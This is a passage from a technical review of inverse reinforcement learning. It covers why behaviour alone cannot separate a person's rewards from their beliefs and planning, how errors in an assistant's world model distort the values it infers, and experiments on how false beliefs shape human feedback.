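The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has objected to this step because a correct pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. If a person's behaviour comes from a particular planner pursuing a particular reward, the shortest program for that behaviour might include both, and every degenerate pair would then have to contain them. A search that tried programs in order of length would then reach the correct pair first. Kokotajlo adds that the argument he is disputing would count equally against physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe by an empty starting state and a law that lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature.

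Armstrong has answered that a correct planner-reward pair yields both the policy and an account of where the person goes wrong. The pair's program must therefore be longer than the policy's, unless the account can be derived from the policy in some simple way, and no one has found one. Kokotajlo replies that this argument assumes the point in dispute. That seems logically right, and the conjecture remains unproven. But Kokotajlo also suspects that simplicity is insufficient in the end, partly because the shortest description of a brain probably does not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. The theorem and the regret bound do not depend on how this dispute is resolved, since neither involves simplicity.

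Simplicity can still help a learner that already has a sensible picture of people. If the driver avoids one bridge but crosses every other bridge in town, "she dislikes bridges" needs an exception for all the others, while "she thinks this one is closed" needs none. The learner favours the second explanation partly because it is shorter and partly because of an assumption that people dislike kinds of things rather than individual things, which the learner did not get from her trips.

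### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. The theorem implies that they cannot have derived these judgments from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and compare the inability to establish them by observation to Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, as is the idea that hardly anyone takes a detour for its own sake.

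Their poker example shows that exactly opposite rewards can make the same action the right move when each is paired with a different belief. Alice holds a full house, and only one possible hand would let Bob beat her. That hand is improbable, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and, going by the odds, expect to win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand.

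An observer could examine Alice's decision procedure. If it starts from the cards, she is after money, and if it starts from Bob's manner, she is after Bob. That helps only if the observer knows what the parts of the procedure represent, which is hard to work out in a human brain. The observer could also watch her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this test already relies on many normative assumptions, including that Alice wants the same thing in both hands, though most people would think it settled the matter.

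In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how little a learner could assume and still recover the right rewards. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner instead of choosing a behavioural model in advance. Their first assumption was that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This constrains the planner across tasks but still allows the reversed pair, so they needed a second assumption and tried two. In one version, they gave the learner the person's rewards for some of the tasks, and it learned the planner from those. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the person is close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit what the person does.

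They tested both on simulated people moving around small grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some of these people were short-sighted or gave in to temptation. Others planned with wrong probabilities for where a move would take them, so their T_H differed from T. The score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward function. Averaged over all the simulated people, assuming optimality scored 67% and assuming Boltzmann rationality scored 80%. Learning the planner from known rewards scored about 90%, and starting from a near-optimal planner scored about 86%.

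When Shah and colleagues removed the near-optimal start, the score dropped to about 3%. Yet on new grids with the walls moved, this version predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves, against 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. Neither figure could be very high, since several moves are often equally good. The result illustrates the theorem, because the network had learned a planner and a reward that together fitted the behaviour well even though the reward was almost useless.

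When people had false beliefs about the dynamics, neither method beat the better of the two standard assumptions by more than about two percentage points, although a learner would not know beforehand which assumption was better. Using a neural network also reduced accuracy. With an optimal person, an exact planning calculation scored 98%, while the learned planners scored 86 or 87%. But when the same person's choices were noisy, the exact calculation scored only 9%, so its advantage depended on having the right model of the person. These results come from simulations with 8,000 demonstrations each. They do not contradict the theorem, because the second assumption supplied information that behaviour could not, but they show that a fairly weak assumption can be enough to recover a useful reward.

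### Beliefs and utilities in economics

Economists and decision theorists had encountered a closely related problem long before. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that if a person's preferences among bets satisfy certain postulates, the person chooses as if they assigned a probability to each event and a utility to each outcome, then picked the bet with the highest expected utility. The probabilities appeared to be unique, so a person's bets would reveal their beliefs.

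*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) uses a case that Robert Aumann put to Savage to explain why a person's bets do not reveal what he believes. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks her chances are even. If she dies, he will enjoy money half as much as before. A bet that pays $100 if she lives is then worth ½ × 100 = 50 to him, and a bet that pays $100 if she dies is worth ½ × ½ × 100 = 25. Savage's method assumes that money is equally useful to him in both cases, so it attributes the whole difference to belief and infers that he puts her chance of survival at two in three, even though he satisfies all of Savage's postulates. If he would be too devastated by her death to care about money, the method infers that he is certain she will live.

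Choices between bets depend only on the product of probability and utility. If you multiply an event's probability by any positive number, divide the utility of every outcome in that event by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one, every choice stays the same. According to Baccelli, the only firm conclusion we can draw about Mr. Smith's beliefs from his bets is that he thinks any event he cares to bet on has some chance of happening.

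The driver's choice has the same structure. As before, the long road costs her 3 and an open bridge 1. Let q be her probability that the bridge is closed, and k the extra cost of turning back if it is. She then expects the bridge to cost 1 + qk. A driver who is 90% sure that the bridge is closed and would lose 4 by turning back expects a cost of 4.6. So does a driver who is 90% sure that it is open but would lose 36, perhaps because she would miss a flight. The two will take the long road equally often at any value of β, though only the first has a badly mistaken belief about the bridge.

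Econometric models of people who make a series of choices over time are close relatives of IRL, and John Rust showed in 1994 that choices do not determine the utilities in such models. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that an economist has to fix three things before looking at the choices: how strongly people discount the future, how the random part of their preferences is distributed, and how much they value one of the options, now and later. Exactly one set of utilities then fits the choices, but if the economist fixes these things differently, another set fits just as well. For example, a student who spends her evenings studying may be thinking of her future salary, or she may enjoy studying and give no thought to the future.

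Even this result relies on the assumption that people's beliefs about what follows from their choices are correct, which is the econometric form of setting T_H equal to T. Magnac and Thesmar call this assumption perfect expectations and describe it as "quite a strong assumption though not surprising".

The remedies all add something to the record of choices. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking Mr. Smith to rank imaginary lotteries with stated odds, such as an even chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$100 and it has failed". Because the odds are given, his own beliefs don't affect his answers, which show that money would be worth half as much to him as a widower. Adjusting his real bets for this difference shows that he thinks the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail. But nobody can offer him a real choice between different odds of his wife's survival,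 and Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. Karni is more optimistic about choices. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni, 2008) recovers a unique set of beliefs from choices among plans that specify how to act and what to bet for each piece of information the person might receive. However, the person's actions have to affect the probabilities, so the method would not help with Mr. Smith, who cannot influence the operation.

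*Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) recovers both beliefs and preferences from a series of choices without assuming that the beliefs are correct. It still assumes that the discount factor and the distribution of the random part are known, and that people choose optimally given their beliefs. When the series has a known end, the method uses how choices change as the end approaches. In the last period the future no longer matters, so choices depend on preferences alone, and earlier choices then show what people expect. This works only if beliefs stay the same throughout. When there is no end date, the method needs an additional variable that affects utility in a simple way and whose behaviour the economist already knows.

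According to the method's estimates from American data on women's employment, women in low-income households overestimated the chance that their income would rise. The estimates also implied that women with low and middle incomes would work more if their expectations were accurate, and women with high incomes would work less. The alternative is to ask people what they expect, as Charles Manski has long urged, but few surveys do so. Machine learning methods that estimate a person's reward and beliefs together also rely on added assumptions or data.

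### The map as a third unknown

All of this work on what choices reveal assumes that the observer's own model of the world is correct. The learner in the theorem has a correct model of the dynamics, and so did the learners that Shah and colleagues tested. An and colleagues allow for people's mistaken expectations but identify the mistakes by comparing those expectations with the income changes in their data. The unknowns are the reward and the planner, which includes the person's beliefs. A navigation assistant adds a third unknown, whether its map is right.

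The one-line proof extends to this case. Shah and colleagues write the planner as a function of a world model and a reward. A planner that ignores both and always returns the observed policy will fit any combination of the two. Without assumptions about the planner, then, choices cannot refute any world model or reward function.

Sensible assumptions about the planner do not remove the difficulty. Suppose that the driver takes the bridge only if she does not mind bridges and believes that this one is open. The map shows it as open, and she takes the long road. Six combinations remain:

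| Does she mind bridges? | She believes the bridge is | The bridge is | Who is wrong about the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Closed | Open | The driver |
| No | Closed | Closed | The assistant |
| Yes | Open | Open | Nobody |
| Yes | Open | Closed | Both |
| Yes | Closed | Open | The driver |
| Yes | Closed | Closed | The assistant |

An assistant that knew the bridge was open could rule out half of these. One that does not know has to keep them all, and learning more about the driver will not be enough. Suppose she says, truthfully, that she does not mind bridges and thinks this one is closed. This separates her reward from her beliefs, but it leaves the first two rows, in which the assistant should do opposite things. Her reward, belief and reasoning are identical in both, so the assistant cannot choose between them by favouring simple explanations of her behaviour either.

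The meaning of "error" also becomes less definite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how irrational a person is by regret, the value she loses compared with the best policy in the true environment. An assistant can calculate regret only from its own map. If its map shows the bridge as open, it will calculate that she loses 2 every morning, the difference in cost between the two roads. If the bridge is actually closed and turning back would bring the cost to 5, she loses nothing, and an assistant that talked her into trying the bridge would make her lose 2.

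The map is the easiest of the unknowns to check, because a camera at the river or a traffic bulletin could show whether the bridge is open. Separating what she wants from how she plans, by contrast, requires assumptions no matter how much anyone observes. An assistant that cannot check the river has to infer her reward using the map it has, and a separate set of theorems covers how far a small error in that map can shift the inferred reward.

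## What a wrong world model does to the inferred values

In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that a world model with nearly correct dynamics does not guarantee that the inferred reward will rank policies nearly correctly. They had proved in 2023 that the standard models of behaviour need exactly the right dynamics to guarantee the right ranking. At that time they presumed that nearly correct dynamics would give a similar ranking, and left the question for later work.

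### When is a model robust?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat a behavioural model as a function f that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The learner assumes f, but the person really behaves according to another function, g. If the person's true reward is R\*, the learner observes the policy g(R\*) and settles on a reward R_h that would produce the same policy under its own model:

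f(R_h) = g(R\*)

The learner has unlimited data here, so any error comes from the model. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart, so the learner always lands close to the truth.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart, so the learner would also have landed close to the truth if its model had been right.
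- f can produce every policy that g can produce, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
- f and g differ for at least one reward.

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to measure how far apart they are. Multiplying a reward by a thousand produces a large difference even though the ranking of policies stays the same, and negating a tiny reward reverses the ranking but produces only a small difference. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance known as STARC, which is 0 when two rewards rank policies identically and 1 when they rank them in reverse. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is small, a policy chosen for the inferred reward loses the person only a small share of what is at stake under the true one.

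### Any error in the dynamics is enough

Theorem 5 of the 2024 paper applies to every behavioural model in which people care only about each action's average reward over its possible outcomes, including all three standard models. For these models, if the learner's model uses one set of dynamics and the person plans with another, the learner's model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however close the two sets are.

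To see why, suppose that the driver's bridge sometimes jams. A car that sets out over it gets across with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets stuck. Getting across is worth 9 − k to her, and getting stuck is worth 9 + 9k. On average the bridge is worth

0.9 × (9 − k) + 0.1 × (9 + 9k) = 9

whatever k is. Let the long road be worth 10. A driver who puts her chances at 0.9 will then prefer the long road by the same margin for every k, and her choices contain no information about k. If the probability is 0.89, the average becomes 9 + 0.1k:

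| k | Getting across | Getting stuck | Bridge at 0.90 | Bridge at 0.89 | Better road at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Long road |
| 1,000 | −991 | 9,009 | 9 | 109 | Bridge |
| −1,000 | 1,009 | −8,991 | 9 | −91 | Long road |

With k = 1,000, a change of one percentage point in the probability reverses the ranking of the two roads. An error of δ moves the average by 10δk, so a smaller error also reverses the ranking if k is large enough. An error of one in a million does so for any k above 100,000.

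The theorem holds whichever of the two dynamics is true, so it covers both the user's error and the learner's. Suppose the true probability is 0.89 and the assistant knows it, but the driver believes it is 0.9. A driver with k = 0 and a driver with k = 1,000 behave identically, so the assistant infers the same reward for both. The bridge is actually worth 9 to one and 109 to the other, so the assistant must be badly wrong about at least one of them. Now suppose the driver knows the true probability, but the assistant's map has it as 0.9. She values the bridge at 9, and on the assistant's map every k explains that equally well. If the assistant settles on k = 1,000, it has inferred a reward under which she should be taking the bridge at the true probability. The mistake stays hidden while the assistant plans with the same wrong map, because the bridge is still worth only 9 on that map. It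 appears when somebody corrects the map, which is also when the extra reward on the gate in Nottingham would have started to do harm.

The example also weakens the case for inferring a person's reward with the dynamics she believes in and then planning with the true ones. An assistant could know that the driver believes in 0.9 and that the truth is 0.89, and still not know which k to plan with. Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that none of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies once the dynamics change, even when the model of the person is perfect. So besides identifying a false belief, an assistant needs some limit on what the person might want.

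Large errors in the dynamics can do the same damage without a reward as bizarre as 9,009 for getting stuck on a bridge. Skalse and Abate describe a grid on which an agent can step up, down, left or right. If the floor is slippery, a step to the right takes the agent right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these three moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left and give nothing for moving straight up or down. On a slippery floor, a step to the right averages 1 under either function, and a step to the left averages −1. On a dry floor, every step goes where the agent aims it, so the first function favours going right and the second favours going left, but a person who wrongly thinks the floor is slippery behaves the same way under both.

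### Misjudging how noisy a person is

A wrong rationality coefficient, β, does much less harm than a wrong model of what the person believes about the world. In the Boltzmann formula, β appears only as a multiplier of value, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. A learner that assumes β = 1 for a person whose β is 2 will infer rewards twice as large as they should be but still rank every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that the Boltzmann model preserves the ranking of policies under any error in β but no other kind of error.

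This result assumes that the learner knows the person's policy exactly. Ghosal and colleagues found that with little data, a learner whose β is too high still reads too much into a few slips. The result also assumes a single β for all of a person's choices, so it does not cover a driver who is careful in the morning and careless at night. Even where the result holds, the size of the rewards matters when an assistant serves two people. If the assistant has doubled one person's rewards, it will give her twice the weight it should.

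Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor γ, however small, rules out a guarantee better than 0.5, just as an error in the dynamics does. The learner can add reward to one step and subtract a compensating amount from the next, but the two cancel only at the discount factor it assumed.

### How likely is the worst case?

A model fails the robustness test if the inference goes badly wrong for even one possible reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which proposes learning the link between behaviour and reward from examples where the reward is known, summarises the 2023 results by saying that a wrong behavioural model "almost always" produces incorrect rewards. This is fair in the sense that hardly any wrong models are harmless for every possible reward, but it would go too far to conclude that inference almost always fails for real people. The reward that makes a model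 fail may be one that nobody has, and the theorem doesn't show how often real preferences cause trouble.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. Their learner picks the reward parameters θ that make the observed actions most probable. They measure error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

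Hong and colleagues start with a worst case. When actions are continuous, for any dataset and any model there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. They construct this person by adding a quirk at exactly the actions in the dataset. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and someone whose parameter θ is near 0 likes low numbers but greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. If the only action in the data is a 1, the learner infers that θ is near 1. They think this is unlikely in practice, which seems right, since a person's quirks would have to coincide with the data the learner happened to collect.

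Their main result is an upper bound:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the person's policy and the model's

Here θ̃ is the inferred parameter, θ\* is the true one, and c is a constant that depends on how sharply the policies respond to θ. If the person plans with the wrong dynamics, the divergence is in turn at most

2 × |A| × R_max × Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Δ is the largest gap between the believed and assumed transition probabilities, added up over next states. The bound therefore shrinks in proportion to the error in the dynamics, which is exactly what Theorem 5 denies in general.

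The bound is often too large to be useful. Hong and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds with five actions, a goal worth 3 and a γ of 0.98, which make the multiplier on Δ 75,000. Getting one probability wrong by a percentage point makes Δ 0.02, so the bound allows a divergence of up to 1,500. The experiments are more informative. A simulated person could head past squares of lava to the goal or stop at a nearer point worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray, which the person underestimated, and the learner had to infer what the goal was worth. The error in the inferred value rose less than proportionally with the divergence between the policies. Hong and colleagues found the same in a spacecraft-landing game, where simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines accelerated the craft and the learner had to infer where they were trying to land.

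They also had ten people play the landing game. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The closer the mixture was to the human policy, the smaller the error in the inferred landing site. This is encouraging, but these models improved by moving straight toward the human policy, while a real improvement might correct one bias and leave another untouched. More importantly, the unknown reward in all these experiments was a single number, so no part of it could represent k.

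Skalse and Abate raise three objections to this work. Distance between parameters is a poor measure of whether two rewards rank policies similarly. The bound requires that exactly one reward fit the data best, which is false in most real problems. It also requires strong log-concavity, which means roughly that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it cannot become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues do not establish when that holds, and they give a simple case where it fails, a 3 × 3 grid on which moving up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

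The objection about uniqueness matters most. In the jamming bridge example, every k fits the driver's behaviour equally well, so the conditions for the upper bound are not met. The two papers do not contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues assume away the ambiguity that Theorem 5 relies on, and they say they do so to study sensitivity on its own. The objection about distance is weaker in the landing game, where a small error in θ is a small error in the inferred landing spot. It is still disputed whether a learner of human preferences can justifiably assume that so few rewards are possible.

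### What bounded or simple rewards rule out

A bound on the size of rewards rules out the most extreme examples. If the probability of getting across is off by δ, the value of the bridge changes by δ times the difference between the values of getting stuck and getting across. For an error of one percentage point to reverse the ranking, that difference has to exceed 100, even though the values of the two roads differ by only 1. If the assistant can safely assume that the difference is at most 50, the error changes the bridge's value by at most half a point, which is too little to reverse the ranking. A bound helps much less against a large error. If the bridge really works half the time, it is worth 9 + 4k, so k = 2 makes it worth 17, well ahead of the long road. Getting across is then worth 7 and getting stuck 27, which is odd, but the difference of 20 is well within the bound of 50.

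Strictly speaking, a bound does not restore ε-robustness, because the counterexample can be made arbitrarily small. Suppose one driver gets −1 for crossing the bridge and 9 for getting stuck, another gets 1 and −9, and the long road is worth 0 to both. If the probability of crossing is 0.9, the bridge averages 0 for both drivers. If it is 0.89, the bridge averages 0.1 for the first and −0.1 for the second, so they should take different roads. Under STARC, this is the largest possible error because the ranking is exactly reversed, even though taking the wrong road loses a driver only 0.1 points. Whether that matters depends on whether the designers care about the share of the available benefit that the person loses or the amount.

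Restricting the form of the reward can also constrain the learner less than it seems to. A designer might forbid any reward that depends on how an action turns out, so that the learner can attach a value to setting out over the bridge but not to getting stuck on the way. Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that the learner keeps much of its freedom under this restriction. It can still attach a reward to sitting in the stuck car afterwards, and subtract the average of that reward from the value of setting out.

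A stricter designer could let the assistant learn only one number, how much the driver dislikes each minute of travel. That excludes k. But if she also minds being stranded for reasons unrelated to travel time, the learner cannot represent her true reward, just as the robot could not represent distance from a person's body. Skalse and Abate describe a middle way. Suppose that a set of plausible rewards contains the true one with 95% probability, that the learner chooses from this set whenever it can, and that its model is ε-robust within the set. Then the inferred reward is within ε of the truth at least 95% of the time. They do not identify a realistic set of human preferences that would meet these conditions.

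### Learning from someone in different conditions

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study bounded rewards that depend only on the state. In their setting the demonstrator and the learner really do face different dynamics, like two drivers whose cars handle differently. The learner tries to visit each state as often as the demonstrator did. Compared with learning from someone under its own dynamics, it loses at most

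γ × R_max × d / (1 − γ)²

where d measures the gap between the two dynamics in the same way as Δ. With rewards between −1 and 1, one probability off by a percentage point and a γ of 0.9, the loss is at most 1.8 out of a possible 20. With a γ of 0.99 it is at most 198 out of a possible 200. A learner that plans far ahead therefore gets almost no protection from this bound, even when its dynamics are nearly right.

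In the paper's example of how the loss arises, the learner mistakes an accident for a preference. The demonstrator always chooses an action that usually leads to a good state but leads to a bad one with probability ε. In the learner's model, the same action never fails. The learner sees the demonstrator sometimes end up in the bad state, and it can match that record only by going there on purpose equally often. In the same way, an assistant whose map showed a bridge as perfectly reliable might conclude that a driver who was occasionally stranded there wanted to be. The loss in the example is proportional to the mismatch, as in the bound, though smaller by a factor of 1 − γ.

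Viano and colleagues propose having the learner assume an opponent who seizes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst available move. The learner can then attribute mishaps to the opponent instead of the demonstrator's wishes. If the opponent's strength matches the size of the mismatch, the loss in the example disappears. In grid worlds with up to 20% noise, this method did better than the standard one as the mismatch grew, but sometimes did slightly worse when the mismatch was small. The designer has to guess the size of the mismatch in advance, and a guess that is too low brings back the steady loss of the standard method.

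Viano and colleagues' results apply only partly to a navigation assistant with an out-of-date map. They score the learner in its own environment, whose dynamics it knows, whereas the assistant has to send people down real roads, which may differ from its map. They also measure how well the learner performs, so a small loss in performance does not show that it correctly inferred what the demonstrator wanted.

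Observing people under several different dynamics removes much of the ambiguity. If the driver knows that the bridge works only half the time on icy days, it is worth 9 + 4k to her then. With k = 0 she will still prefer the long road, and with k = 1,000 she will take the bridge. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that demonstrations under linearly independent transition matrices guarantee a reward that transfers to new dynamics, even if they do not fully determine it.

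In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics under which it receives demonstrations. It first requests demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then repeatedly chooses the set it expects to reveal most about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of. They prove that, once the learner has enough initial data, its loss after n rounds falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, and that this rate does not depend on how many sets of dynamics are available. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

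Their guarantee assumes that rewards are bounded and built from known features, and that the demonstrator plans well under dynamics the learner also knows. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the demonstrator falls short of that. So variety helps a learner whose world model is right each time, but an assistant that did not know the day was icy would still misread the change in the driver's behaviour as a fact about her wishes.

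### Options the person never had

When a bridge closes and the map still shows it as open, the error is large, because the learner thinks the driver turned down an option she never had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) examine mistakes of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping because she has not noticed the cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will wrongly conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

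Freedman and colleagues sort the mistakes by whether the person really had the best option on either list, and by how the robot's list of options differs from the person's. They simulated people demonstrating paths across grids with patches of lava, and measured regret, meaning how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the right list:

| Class | Did the person have the best option? | The robot's list | Mean regret |
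|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options she lacked | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options she lacked | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. Where the person had the best option available, the mistakes also did no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and each list is equally likely to be the robot's or the person's. Swapping the two lists turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one, so the two cancel. This result holds only on average, so a particular robot with a wrong list can still do badly.

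The worst failures are in class B3, where regret reaches 24.7. Suppose that the bridge is closed and the driver can choose between the long road, at a cost of 3, and a mountain road, at a cost of 6. She takes the long road. The assistant's map shows the bridge as open, at a cost of 1, and omits the mountain road. According to that map, she picked the worst road available. If the assistant can learn only how much she cares about the cost of a trip, it will infer that she wants the cost to be as high as possible, when she actually wants it to be as low as possible.

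If the map also showed the mountain road, the mistake would belong to class B2. The assistant would see that she had passed over a road worse than the one she took, and would conclude that she cares a little about cost, which is in the right direction but too weak. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring toward a long list of options, which makes the disastrous class less likely but allows some milder errors.

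The example also shows a drawback of keeping the reward simple. Learning a single number protected the assistant from absurd values of k when its map was slightly off, but with the bridge closed and the mountain road missing, the only explanation left to it is that she wants to waste her time. An assistant that could also learn a dislike of bridges might have inferred that she dislikes them. It would still be wrong about her, but it would keep sending her down the long road, which is the best road she has.

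## Estimating a person's false beliefs from their actions

Several methods try to estimate T_H from a person's actions, so that a learner doesn't mistake their false beliefs for preferences. These methods can work only if people's beliefs about the world detectably affect their behaviour. Two recent experiments measured this effect by giving people different beliefs and comparing their feedback.

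### How much beliefs change feedback

Shaheen and colleagues had 211 participants plan a walk for a cartoon elf. They showed each participant a picture of dry grass or ice, then told them whether the ground was stable or slippery. They scored the feedback by how closely the paths people favoured resembled the best paths for slippery ground, which keep well away from the holes, rather than the best paths for stable ground, which are straighter.

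The indirect effect, which is the part of the instructions' effect on this score that went through people's risk ratings, averaged −0.460 standard deviations of the score, with a 95% interval from −0.649 to −0.283. It was negative because people who read that the ground was stable saw less risk and so favoured straighter paths. The effect did not differ detectably among the three kinds of feedback, so a designer cannot expect to avoid it by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

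The rest of the instructions' effect was, on average, at least as large as the indirect effect. It was −0.475 for people who had seen grass and −0.662 for people who had seen ice, which was twice the indirect effect for the ice group. One possible reason is that a single question with a five-point scale measured people's beliefs too crudely, which would make the estimate of the indirect effect too low. That estimate could also be too high, because Shaheen and colleagues assigned the instructions at random but could not assign the risk ratings. A cautious person might both report more risk and choose longer paths, whatever she believed about the ground. They reduced this problem by measuring each person's view of the risk and preferred path beforehand.

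Unlike the participants, people who watch a real robot cross the ground safely can change their minds. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching would correct every false belief, because a cautious person may never let the robot take the path that would prove her wrong, just as a driver who is sure the bridge is closed won't go and look. Nobody has yet shown how well the result carries over from small grids to physical robots or real driving, where misconceptions are usually subtler.

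People can also be wrong about the agent they are training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of an agent's behaviour and the agent learns from their choices. In their example, a person compares a car driving along the edge of a cliff with one taking a longer road inland. She may prefer the cliff road because it is faster and she thinks the car will always drive that well. The car then learns to take the cliff road, and if it drives less well after training than the one she saw, it may go over the edge.

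Dandekar and colleagues propose that people judge an action by how things would turn out if the agent then behaved as they expect. They prove, in a simplified setting without noise, that if a person's estimate of one action's value is δ away from what it would be under the beliefs that would produce the best agent, the agent she trains loses at most δ / (1 − γ), which is 10δ when γ is 0.9.

They also simulated agents crossing a small grid with two cliff squares. Some agents moved at random part of the time. Agents that never moved at random scored 7.92 when the simulated labeller knew this, but 3.47 when she thought half their moves were random. Agents that moved at random half the time scored −7.36 when she knew this and −8.45 when she thought they never did. But accurate beliefs did not always give the best result. Agents that moved at random 10% of the time scored 3.11 when she thought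 they never did and 1.47 when she knew the correct rate.

In the human study, some participants watched a simulated self-driving car that drove well, others watched one that drifted across lanes and crashed, and a third group watched nothing. All participants then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally but more cautiously in one clip than in the other. After attention checks and balancing of the groups, 138 of the 259 participants remained, and the analysis used only their extremely confident answers. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the difference was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from those who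 had watched nothing.

People who had seen the crash video also wrote less favourable comments about the car's skills, according to ratings that Dandekar and colleagues obtained from the language model GPT-4. This suggests that the video changed what people thought of this particular car, rather than only making them more careful in general. Together the two experiments are good evidence that beliefs affect feedback in a predictable direction. They do not show how often users have false beliefs about a robot beforehand, because the experimenters induced the beliefs themselves.

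### Fitting beliefs to tasks with a known goal

Dandekar and colleagues propose correcting people's false beliefs before asking for feedback, by showing them a representative sample of what the agent currently does. A learner that cannot do this can try to infer the beliefs instead. Ordinary IRL assumes the dynamics are known and infers the reward. Reddy and colleagues do the reverse, using practice tasks with known goals to infer the dynamics a person believes in. Economists can also infer beliefs when they know people's goals. Rawat and Rust mention a study that estimated professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning, which was possible because it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game.

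A program normally learns dynamics from records of what followed each action, but such records would give it only the real dynamics, T. They don't include what the person expected to happen, so the program has to infer that from the actions she thought worth taking.

Reddy and colleagues assume that people follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. They calculate the value Q of each action in the usual way, but with T_H in place of T, and with the value of a state defined as

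V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the available actions a

Researchers call the results soft Q-values because V combines the values of all the actions instead of taking only the highest. If two actions are worth 2 and 0, the ordinary value of the state is 2 and the soft value is about 2.13. The extra 0.13 comes from having a second action available.

Any candidate for T_H now implies a value for every action, and the values imply how likely the person was to act as she did. The program looks for the T_H that makes her recorded actions most likely. In practice it adjusts T_H and the Q-values together, to make this total as small as possible:

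−Σ log P(recorded action) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

Here δ(s, a) is the gap between Q(s, a) and the value implied by T_H and the known reward, and ρ sets the weight of the penalty on these gaps. The likelihood term favors Q-values that explain the person's actions, while the penalty favors Q-values consistent with her supposed beliefs. Each task has its own Q-values, but all tasks share one T_H.

Practice on a single task is not enough to identify a person's false beliefs. Suppose a person on a grid is trying to reach a particular square and presses "left". She might think "left" will take her straight to the target, however far away it is, and a belief of this kind can explain any button she presses from any square. But if she also presses "left" from the same square when she has a different target, a belief that the button leads to the old target no longer explains her choice. In simulations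 on a grid of 49 squares, the estimates of T_H became more accurate as Reddy and colleagues added practice tasks with different targets.

They also tried limiting what a person could believe, using what they call an action-intent prior:

T_H(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, b) × f(b | s, a), summed over the available actions b

The function f gives the probability that a person who takes action a expects the result that action b actually has. The person may be wrong about which control does what, but can only expect results that one of the controls can produce. This assumption helped when a simulated user had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere on the grid. The results were less consistent when the mix-up varied from square to square.

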